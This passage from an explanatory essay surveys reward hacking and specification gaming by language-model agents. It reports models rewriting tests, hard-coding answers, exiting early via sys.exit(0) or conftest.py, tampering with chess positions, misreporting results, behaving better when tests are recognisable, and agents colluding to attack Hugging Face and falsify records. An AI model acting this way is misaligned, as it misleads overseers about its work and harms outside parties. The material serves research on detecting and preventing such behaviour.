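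Some otherwise puzzling results fit this view. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, it also began saying it wanted to harm people. Nothing in the training data mentioned harming people, but someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers kept essentially the same code but changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious in other ways, which fits because writing insecure code on request doesn't imply anything bad about the writer.

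In another test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to hide its goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any later training rewarded such a goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI. A thought experiment that Bostrom used to illustrate inhuman goals has thus become part of the human text from which models learn how an AI might behave.

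Marks and colleagues give two main reasons why such characters might survive RL. First, if later training adds little that is new, most of the finished model will come from pretraining. Second, once a model can simulate people who pursue goals, training can probably adapt that ability more easily than build a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They say that developers scaled up later training substantially in 2025, and their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the persona model did not become a noticeably worse guide to behaviour. They expect that much larger amounts of RL could weaken the first reason.

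They also report evidence that doesn't fit their account. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL alone, so training can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without any human character behind it. In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue the text. In one case, it produced the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The pretrained model it was built from usually gave the two results about equal odds. The finished model was continuing the user's message, not speaking as the Assistant, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow spread beyond that character.

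One of their possibilities resembles the older kind of search. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to which one holds the user's attention. Each reply would sound like a person. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it, and someone who studied only the characters would miss this. The search would choose among human-like plans, as the penalty formula suggests, but the score would determine which of them the user saw.

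### Beyond what people have written

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona model as roughly true of today's systems but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. According to the essay, a model's character can affect both which plans it thinks of and which one it chooses. Suppose a robot run by Claude wants to make coffee and there is a baby in the way. A friendly character is unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and if it did, it would reject the idea because of what would happen to the baby.

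Heavy RLVR would make both of these steps better at whatever the training rewards. It would also have to take the model into situations that its training text has no examples of, since nobody has ever described how a real superintelligence behaved. The critic thinks the character will change along the way, but not the way a person changes by learning and reflecting, because solving programming and mathematics problems over and over is nothing like growing up.

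One commenter replied that this compares RL with an unspecified ideal, and that drugs or surgery to make people much more intelligent might distort their values too. Another expected that the traits training had strengthened would persist, because a model won't suddenly notice that it is superintelligent and start guessing how a superintelligence would behave. This commenter worried more about a character that had only pretended to be good from the start. Both replies are reasonable, but neither commenter gave evidence about systems close to superintelligence.

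Byrnes ends up closer to the critic. In his 2026 essay, he expects the protection that comes from imitation to be lost whether or not language models get far beyond what people already know. If they continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they never will, and developers will eventually turn to another kind of AI that can. If someone finds a way to take language models that far, he thinks it will have to draw on the full power of consequentialist search.

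The old failures would then return in the future systems Byrnes has in mind, which would learn more as brains do, because reward would have to build their behaviour from nothing. Like Sims and the team that trained the robot arm, programmers would write that reward in code, and the system would learn from what the code rewards, whatever they had intended. In preference tuning, by contrast, reward only adjusts behaviour that already exists. Byrnes notes that if developers optimise too hard against a learned reward model, the language model tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as one word over and over.

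In the comments, Byrnes illustrates the argument by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would invent new sciences, as humanity did. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that errors would pile up unless those decisions depended on results, and that the influence of pretraining would fade over the centuries.

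The penalty formula shows how this could happen even if each change were mild. Suppose developers train a model with a penalty, then treat the result as the new starting point and do it again with the same reward. After n rounds the ideal result is

πₙ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( n · r(y) / β )

so n gentle rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty n times weaker. If each round merely doubles the odds of non-human plans relative to human-like ones, a lead of 100 to 1 disappears in seven rounds. But the lead shrinks only if non-human plans score higher. If the two kinds score equally well, it survives any number of rounds.

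A commenter challenged the choice itself, arguing that people invented writing and science by pursuing goals, but most did so without becoming ruthless, because social instincts shaped those goals. A model that can imitate those instincts along with everything else might also imitate the way people invent things. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating Joe as he is today, or as he is after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not at imitating how Joe learns a subject that their training data doesn't cover.

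Experiments could eventually settle that claim about what models can learn. If Byrnes is wrong, his two branches are not the only ones, because a system could go well beyond human knowledge by a process it had learned from people. In practice, though, the commenter was not much more hopeful. They thought language models with more RL and better memory could probably fill the box, but that developers would probably make them ruthless by accident unless they knew exactly what they were doing or got extremely lucky.

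## Have language-model agents gamed their tasks too?

Learning from human text has not stopped language models from gaming their tasks. By 2025, developers were running them as agents, in a loop where the model could execute commands, edit files and see the results. In June of that year METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which includes counts of gaming in METR's own evaluations. OpenAI's model o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, an agent might change the function that measured the time.

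This would be one entry on Krakovna's list. The same model gamed about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench and 0.7 percent on another set of tasks. One likely reason is that RE-Bench let agents read the code that computed their score. The old lists rarely recorded the number of runs, so they couldn't have shown such a difference.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that METR's report mainly concerned o3 and that METR released only three of its coding tasks, which makes the work hard for others to repeat.

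They make a similar complaint about a well-known chess experiment, which used a single toy setting. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told models to beat a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models edited the stored position of the pieces instead of playing on. OpenAI's o1-preview tried something like this in about 37 percent of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11 percent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

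That hint matters a lot because it almost suggests that the model should try something else. The experiment shows that some models would tamper with the game without the hint, but we can infer little from its rates about other tasks or wordings.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests has gamed them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this difficulty by using tasks that can't be passed honestly. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might describe a function that should return 4 for a certain input, while the test passes only if it returns 5. Any program that passes must have departed from the instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

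The researchers made two versions of every task. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in one test. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy that demanded a different answer, so the tests also contradicted each other. Each version had 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. For the software repairs, they checked that neither the known correct solution nor an unchanged program could pass. They couldn't do this for the short problems, which came without standard solutions.

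The eight models tested could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the one-off software repairs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 48 percent. With 349 tasks, the sampling error on each of these figures is about 5 percentage points either way. On the one-off short problems, GPT-5 passed 3 out of 103, or 2.9 percent.

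GenProg gamed its tests because they were its only information about what the programmer wanted. These models also had written instructions, which they often broke.

On the short problems, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting version. In the loosest, they told models to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, and GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases. GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt no longer mentioned passing the tests and so no longer contradicted itself. In the strictest prompt, they told models to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to tailor their code to it. This reduced GPT-5's rate to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent.

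The same approach helped much less on the software repairs, where a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help worked better for some models. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the main experiment, which didn't offer this option, agents kept receiving feedback about failed tests even if they had explained the problem.

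Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved most of the performance on those tasks and stopped models from rewriting the tests, though models could still write code that treated the test cases specially.

These figures describe what models do when honest work can't succeed, which is not the normal situation. If 2 percent of a company's programming tasks have a faulty test, and a model cheats on 54 percent of those and on nothing else, it cheats on about 1 percent of all its tasks. The true figure could be higher, because models also cheat on solvable tasks. The researchers used other language models to look for cheating on the original benchmarks, and most of the flagged runs they checked did involve cheating.

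Even with an impossible test, it can be unclear why a model departed from its instructions. In one run, Opus 4.1 was told to make database software use a newer setting, but the altered test expected the old setting to take priority. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The code departs from the instructions either way, but only inventing an excuse would be "cheating" in the ordinary sense.

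### Gaming beyond programming, and the effect of RL

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a computer checks the result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which didn't involve code. In one, a model handles customer complaints and is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its service. The temptation is to withhold the link from angry customers. The researchers measured

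gaming rate = max(0, share of angry customers sent no link − share of friendly customers sent no link)

which is zero for a model that simply forgets the link equally often with both groups. In another setting, a salesperson has missed a quota and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code in one run of this task, found that it checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary of the missing article.

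Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. But Sonnet 3.7 was among the worst in *ImpossibleBench*, so a model that rarely games one kind of task can often game another.

The researchers also compared four pairs of released models, each with one version from before RL on reasoning tasks and one from after it. The later version gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. The effect was largest in programming, where the rate roughly quadrupled on average. The rate rose by 43 percent in the other settings.

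This is the best available evidence that the RL stage adds to gaming, since the two models in each pair share most of their training. But some of the increase must come from RL making the later versions more capable, rather than from a greater inclination to game. Some of the earlier models struggled to get through the more complicated settings at all, so they had no opportunity to game them. The earlier versions also gamed to some extent, so RL wasn't the only source of the behaviour.

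The size of the effect depends heavily on the tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a 56 percent rise from DeepSeek's V3 to its descendant R1. On a different benchmark, cited in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), V3 gamed 0.6 percent of tasks and R1-Zero, another model trained from V3 by RL, gamed 13.9 percent. That is a 23-fold increase, mostly because the starting rate was so low. The survey recommends giving the absolute rates along with any such multiple and warns against drawing a general law from one family of models.

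In these experiments, all the models gamed slightly more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, although more time to reason could in principle make a model reconsider a shortcut. The margins of error overlapped for half of the models, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models' gaming rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning.

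### An evaluation that cheating spoiled

In June 2026, gaming interfered with an attempt to measure how capable a model was. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon. If a model has a horizon of two hours, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers:

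| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR says it detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software, but it gives no percentage.

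It is tempting to work out the rate from the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, but the gap mostly depends on which tasks the model cheated on. METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the curve has the form

odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

where b controls how quickly success falls off. At t = h the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50 percent chance.

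Take some invented numbers. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. With b = 0.5, the estimate of h from these tasks alone is:

- 7 hours if the cheating counts as failure, since the odds are 4 to 6
- 64 hours if the researchers discard those runs, since the odds are 4 to 2
- 256 hours if the cheating counts as success, since the odds are 8 to 2

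Four cheating runs are enough to produce a spread much like METR's. If the evaluation also included 90 shorter tasks on which the model never cheated, the model would have cheated in only 4 percent of all runs. The real fit uses tasks of many lengths at once, but a modest overall rate of cheating can still ruin the estimate if the cheating is concentrated in the few long tasks that determine it.

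After METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, so every run it had on those tasks must have involved cheating. This is a much stronger statement about the concentration of cheating than an average would be, though it covers only part of the evaluation.

None of the three estimates shows what Sol could do without cheating, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish the task anyway. Counting every shortcut as a failure probably understates Sol's ability, and counting them all as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, but judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate was close to the figure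 for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR also cautions that the agent software's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats. Its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The boat in CoastRunners could affect only other simulated boats, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did real damage to another company while trying to game an evaluation. OpenAI was running several models, including Sol and an unreleased internal model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. Many of the agents that later caused trouble had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use did not let anyone in. The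 benchmark's developers had not intended this.

OpenAI had also meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Over several days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices.

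METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which they hoped records of other runs there would reveal. They did not need to steal answers, because within hours of starting to communicate they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to examine the record of each run and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the records.

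The agents attacked an outside company to learn about a check they expected and were trying to defeat, but OpenAI had not set up that check. According to METR's understanding, the agents could have submitted the string and passed.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the research on cheating to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for others. The agents also developed a way to make the record show one command while another ran, and METR found signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. The cases METR saw were small tests, though more careful tampering would have been harder to find.

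Krakovna's early list included no real example of an agent taking control of its own reward. The ExploitGym agents tried to take control of how OpenAI scored them, but failed during the period METR examined.

The large numbers can mislead. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it, but they were reading one another's messages and following shared plans. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, and n correlated observations carry about as much information as

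n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, the 533 agents would be worth about two. This makes the incident good evidence of what such agents can do together, but poor evidence of how often a similar group would do it again. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most never took part.

METR's investigation had limits. The investigators could not run the internal model that was most involved, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

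### Has gaming become less common?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported improvements. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 wrote the expected answers directly into its code 67 percent less often, on average, than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. *ImpossibleBench* also shows a drop, though it is smaller, and Anthropic helped to fund the work.

Anthropic's later system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, include a test with impossible programming tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the technology site AllThings.How give these rates for three models from 2026:

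| Model | No special instruction | Instruction not to game the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without a special instruction, Opus 4.7 gamed the tests exactly as often as Opus 4.6, but it gamed them less often than Opus 4.6 when told not to. All the figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, which would fit 40 attempts in each condition. If so, Mythos Preview's advantage in the first column is three attempts and could easily be chance. The drop from 37.5 to 12.5 percent in the second column would be ten attempts, which is less likely to be chance.

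Anthropic also gave models impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Opus 4.6 gamed 24 percent of these with a neutral prompt and 31.6 percent with an instruction against it. This kind of instruction did reduce gaming in Mythos Preview, a later model, from 13.3 percent to 3.8 percent.

OpenAI's figures show a larger change. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent. That result doesn't prove Astra would never do it, since a model that misbehaves in 3 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 of them cleanly. The bigger uncertainty is whether results from a test modelled on one incident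 would hold for different temptations. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also says it needs ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

Outside groups have begun to compare models from different companies. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *CheatBench* (2026) in September. It gives agents tasks in ten categories, from mathematical research to office work, and includes planted opportunities to cheat. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11 percent. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39 percent, while models from Google and DeepSeek reached 75 percent and xAI's Grok reached 78 percent.

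In December the security company Gray Swan published another comparison. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each variant was run five times. One agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of gaming, at 0.8 percent, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. The article also reports that Gray Swan developed 12 new safety tests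 with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

Gaming rates differ greatly between developers in both comparisons, so rates as high as those of the worst models are not an unavoidable result of RL. The rates for individual models also differ between the two comparisons. Opus 5.5 games 11 percent of tasks in one and 4.1 percent in the other. In a third set of tests, which peralice (2026) describes in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, its rate was about 30 percent. An average of these rates would not be meaningful, because the tests offer different temptations and use different rules for what counts as gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that anyone who publishes a rate also state how many independent runs it comes from, whether the model could see the tests, how the researchers identified gaming, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

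A falling rate of cheating can also mean that models have learned to recognise tests. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across peralice's tests, and the rate was close to zero in nearly all the environments. In one environment where it still cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had reduced the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

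The added line might hint that someone disapproves of shortcuts, much like the strict prompts in *ImpossibleBench*, so the result doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched. But a good result on an obvious test could still overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere. In some runs Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers its solution used, which peralice at first took for grader errors. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

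METR had raised a related concern in June. It found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate is therefore hard to interpret, though still useful. Researchers can look for hidden gaming by varying how recognisable a test is, as peralice did, or by checking attempts as well as successes.

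*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used the second approach on programming problems that were not already public. The test environment contained no answer to find, so gaming could not succeed, but nearly every model still tried. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some went on to search the whole file system for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. A benchmark that counted only successful cheating would have scored these attempts as honest failures.

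The attempts in Gui's study were concentrated on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. The results are compatible because no task in *ImpossibleBench* has an honest solution, and a simpler program is easier to adapt to a false test. Gui's problems were solvable, so models had less reason to look for the answer when they could work it out.

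Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in RL environments that leaked the answers, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence. This would explain why they kept searching where there was nothing to find. But the experiment used finished models, so confirming the explanation would require training similar models with and without the leaks.

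## When a language model cheats, is its plan human-like or arbitrary?

To judge whether a model's plans resemble human ones, it is more useful to look at how the model cheats and what else changes when it learns to cheat. How often it cheats can't settle the question, because a lazy student and a randomly mutating program could both game 30 percent of their tasks.

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* mentions three ways a language model could learn to hack a task. It could imitate examples of the hack that people wrote, find the hack by chance during RL, or learn to hack other tasks and generalize to this one. The boat in CoastRunners could find its lagoon only by chance during RL.

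### The same gaps in the tests

GenProg, which repairs programs by evolution, is the closest comparison from the old record, because it was also rewarded for code that passes tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models by RL on programming problems that they had deliberately left open to three hacks. A model could:

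- return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds
- stop the program before a test can fail, using the command sys.exit(0), which reports a successful finish
- write a file called conftest.py, which the testing software loads automatically and which can change the results it reports

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, left their problems open to the exit command and to hard-coding, where a program checks for the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. These hacks use much the same gaps that GenProg used:

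| Gap in the test | GenProg | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check too little | Returns an empty list, which is never out of order | Returns the right answers only for the inputs in the tests |
| The program can interfere with the scoring | Deletes the files of correct outputs | Changes the reported results, or returns an object that equals everything |
| The scorer relies on how the program runs | Sleeps forever, which uses no processor time | Exits with a success signal before any test can fail |

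The match is looser in the last row, where GenProg evaded a time limit and the models evaded the tests themselves.

The exploits in the table are alike because the tests had similar gaps, and almost any search that found such a gap would produce something similar. The overlap therefore does little to show whether language models plan like people or search blindly. It does show that learning from human text doesn't stop a system from using these gaps, and that a blind search can find tricks a programmer would understand at once.

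GenProg deleted the target files through a random change to its code, whereas Golechha and colleagues told their models about the hacks, either in the prompt or by training them on about 70,000 invented documents. Before RL, when the prompt didn't describe the hacks, the original models never hacked, and the models trained on the documents hacked very rarely. During RL, all four models learned to hack in most of the runs where the prompt described the hacks. With only the documents, and two runs per model, two models learned to hack and the other two did not.

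So reading about an exploit made a large difference to some of these models, while GenProg couldn't use a description. But because people chose and described the exploits, we can't tell from the experiment which ones the models would have found on their own.

### Permission changes what a model learns

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce. MacDiarmid's team told a model about hacks in the same two ways, then trained it by RL on programming environments from Anthropic's production training where those hacks worked. They then evaluated it in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests.

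According to Jose and Stastny, the models that learned to hack also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could largely prevent the broader misalignment, though not the hacking itself, by adding a line to the training prompt that presented hacking as acceptable. This technique is known as inoculation prompting.

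Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and by the end of training the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, eight of which came from conversations with an AI auditor. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In the tenth, the model worked for a trading firm and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its AI programme.

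Without permission to hack, the five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than runs in which the model never learned to hack. When the prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models hacked but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

Both conditions had the same programming problems, available hacks and reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. GenProg could not have shown a comparable difference, because a comment in the code saying that cheating was allowed would not have affected which variants survived.

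The persona account that Marks and colleagues gave for insecure code suggests an explanation. Suppose training treats each hack as evidence about what kind of character would write it. Then

odds of malicious to well-meaning, given a hack = prior odds × P(hack | malicious) / P(hack | well-meaning)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious programmer would hack a test 50 percent of the time when the instructions forbid it, and a well-meaning one would do so 1 percent of the time. A hack multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the instructions allow hacking and both programmers would do it 90 percent of the time, a hack leaves the odds unchanged. Nobody has shown that a network computes these odds, but the calculation explains why one sentence in the prompt could matter so much.

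Nothing in Sims's creatures connected falling over with dishonesty, so learning to fall over could not make them dishonest in other ways. A language model was trained on a lot of text about cheats and what else they tend to do. The spread of misalignment from cheating to other behaviour is therefore some of the best evidence that human text still shapes a model after RL, even though the result is worse behaviour.

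The spread doesn't require RL or programming. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset in which a user asks for ordinary help but also mentions a flawed measure of success, such as the answer's length or how often it uses a keyword. Jose and Stastny cite this work as a case where training on demonstrations of hacking led to broader misalignment. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a separate set of 8,993 tasks. Models that learned to hack the low-harm tasks then hacked far more often in more serious cases.

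Training towards a good character also appears to carry over, but only partly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), RL that rewarded hacking raised the hacking rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 3 to 38 percent on impossible programming problems. Models given good character training before the RL still learned to hack code, but on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks* they hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same RL.

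Golechha and colleagues had less consistent results than Jose and Stastny. Their models reliably learned to hack, but misalignment varied widely between models and tests. One run framed the colleague 65 percent of the time but tried to disrupt the monitoring system only 4 percent of the time. Permission to hack didn't clearly reduce misalignment, and the highest rates on those two tests came from runs with permission. However, they tried each wording of the prompt in only one run of one model. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence that permission can work, though only for the one model they used.

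### Does the model respond to the meaning or the words?

If models learned from the meaning of an instruction, an unrelated instruction shouldn't have the same effect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this without RL by training a small model to imitate programs that hard-coded the answers to their tests. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test, the model hacked less afterwards under an ordinary prompt. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

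Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, generated answers with one prompt and trained the model on them with another. In their experiment with *School of Reward Hacks*, hacking decreased only if the training prompt was more permissive than the one used to generate the answers. For example, they could generate answers with no special instruction, then train the model as if the user had invited it to exploit the measure of success. Training prompts that were irrelevant or discouraged hacking didn't help.

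These results suggest that meaning matters, but other results fit less well. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model against a lie detector and later found that random prompts worked about as well, because of a side effect of their training method. One of Wichers and colleagues' prompts told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and it became much less effective when they replaced "behave" with "respond", even though most people would read the two versions the same way.

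In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without such a prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training prompt, they did so nearly every time, and many also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. Similarly, a second 2025 paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, separate from Wichers and colleagues', reports that models trained on insecure code showed some broader misalignment when told "You write secure code".

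A person who understood these instructions would not treat an order and its opposite as the same cue. The models seem to have tied the bad behaviour partly to the prompt's topic or wording. Unlike RL, the training Dubiński and colleagues used mostly had models imitate fixed answers, some written by other models. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered misalignment. The exact training prompt still triggered it in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers.

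Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's beliefs about hacking. Before RL, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. One document retells the story of the boat that drove in circles, then describes how hunting for loopholes became a foundation of trustworthy AI.

The training seemed to work, as the model spoke favourably of hacking, defended that view in debates, and approved more of its own hacks than the original model did. But after RL it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than the five earlier runs. If the documents made no difference, the chance that these four runs would have the four highest scores is about 0.8 percent, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five.

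The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misalignment, even though the documents described hacking as good. If so, what a model says about cheating can be a poor guide to what it will learn from cheating. The link probably comes from human text, but a person who sincerely believed hacking was harmless would have less reason to become dishonest by doing it.

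A model can still know that its plan is unacceptable and go ahead with it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. People do this too, but an evolved program can't disapprove of what it is doing.

### How human is the reasoning?

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on a task that involved no cheating. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show it half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the unusual one.

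Each button starts with a 25 percent chance of being the unusual one. If button A shows red on the first press, its chance becomes

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5 percent

The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button currently has the highest chance. A player can therefore lose accuracy by pressing buttons that reveal too little (sampling loss) or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw (inference loss).

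People named the right button in about 61 percent of games, compared with 67.8 percent for perfect play. They lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Models that reasoned at length did about as well overall, but they lost more through sampling (5.1 points) than through inference (2.9). Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0.

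Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of how each player remembers and uses evidence. Longer reasoning generally moved the language models closer to people on these measures, but it didn't make them gather evidence as well as people do. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference. The difference is evidence against treating a model as a person, but a weakness in choosing which button to press is very different from an alien plan.

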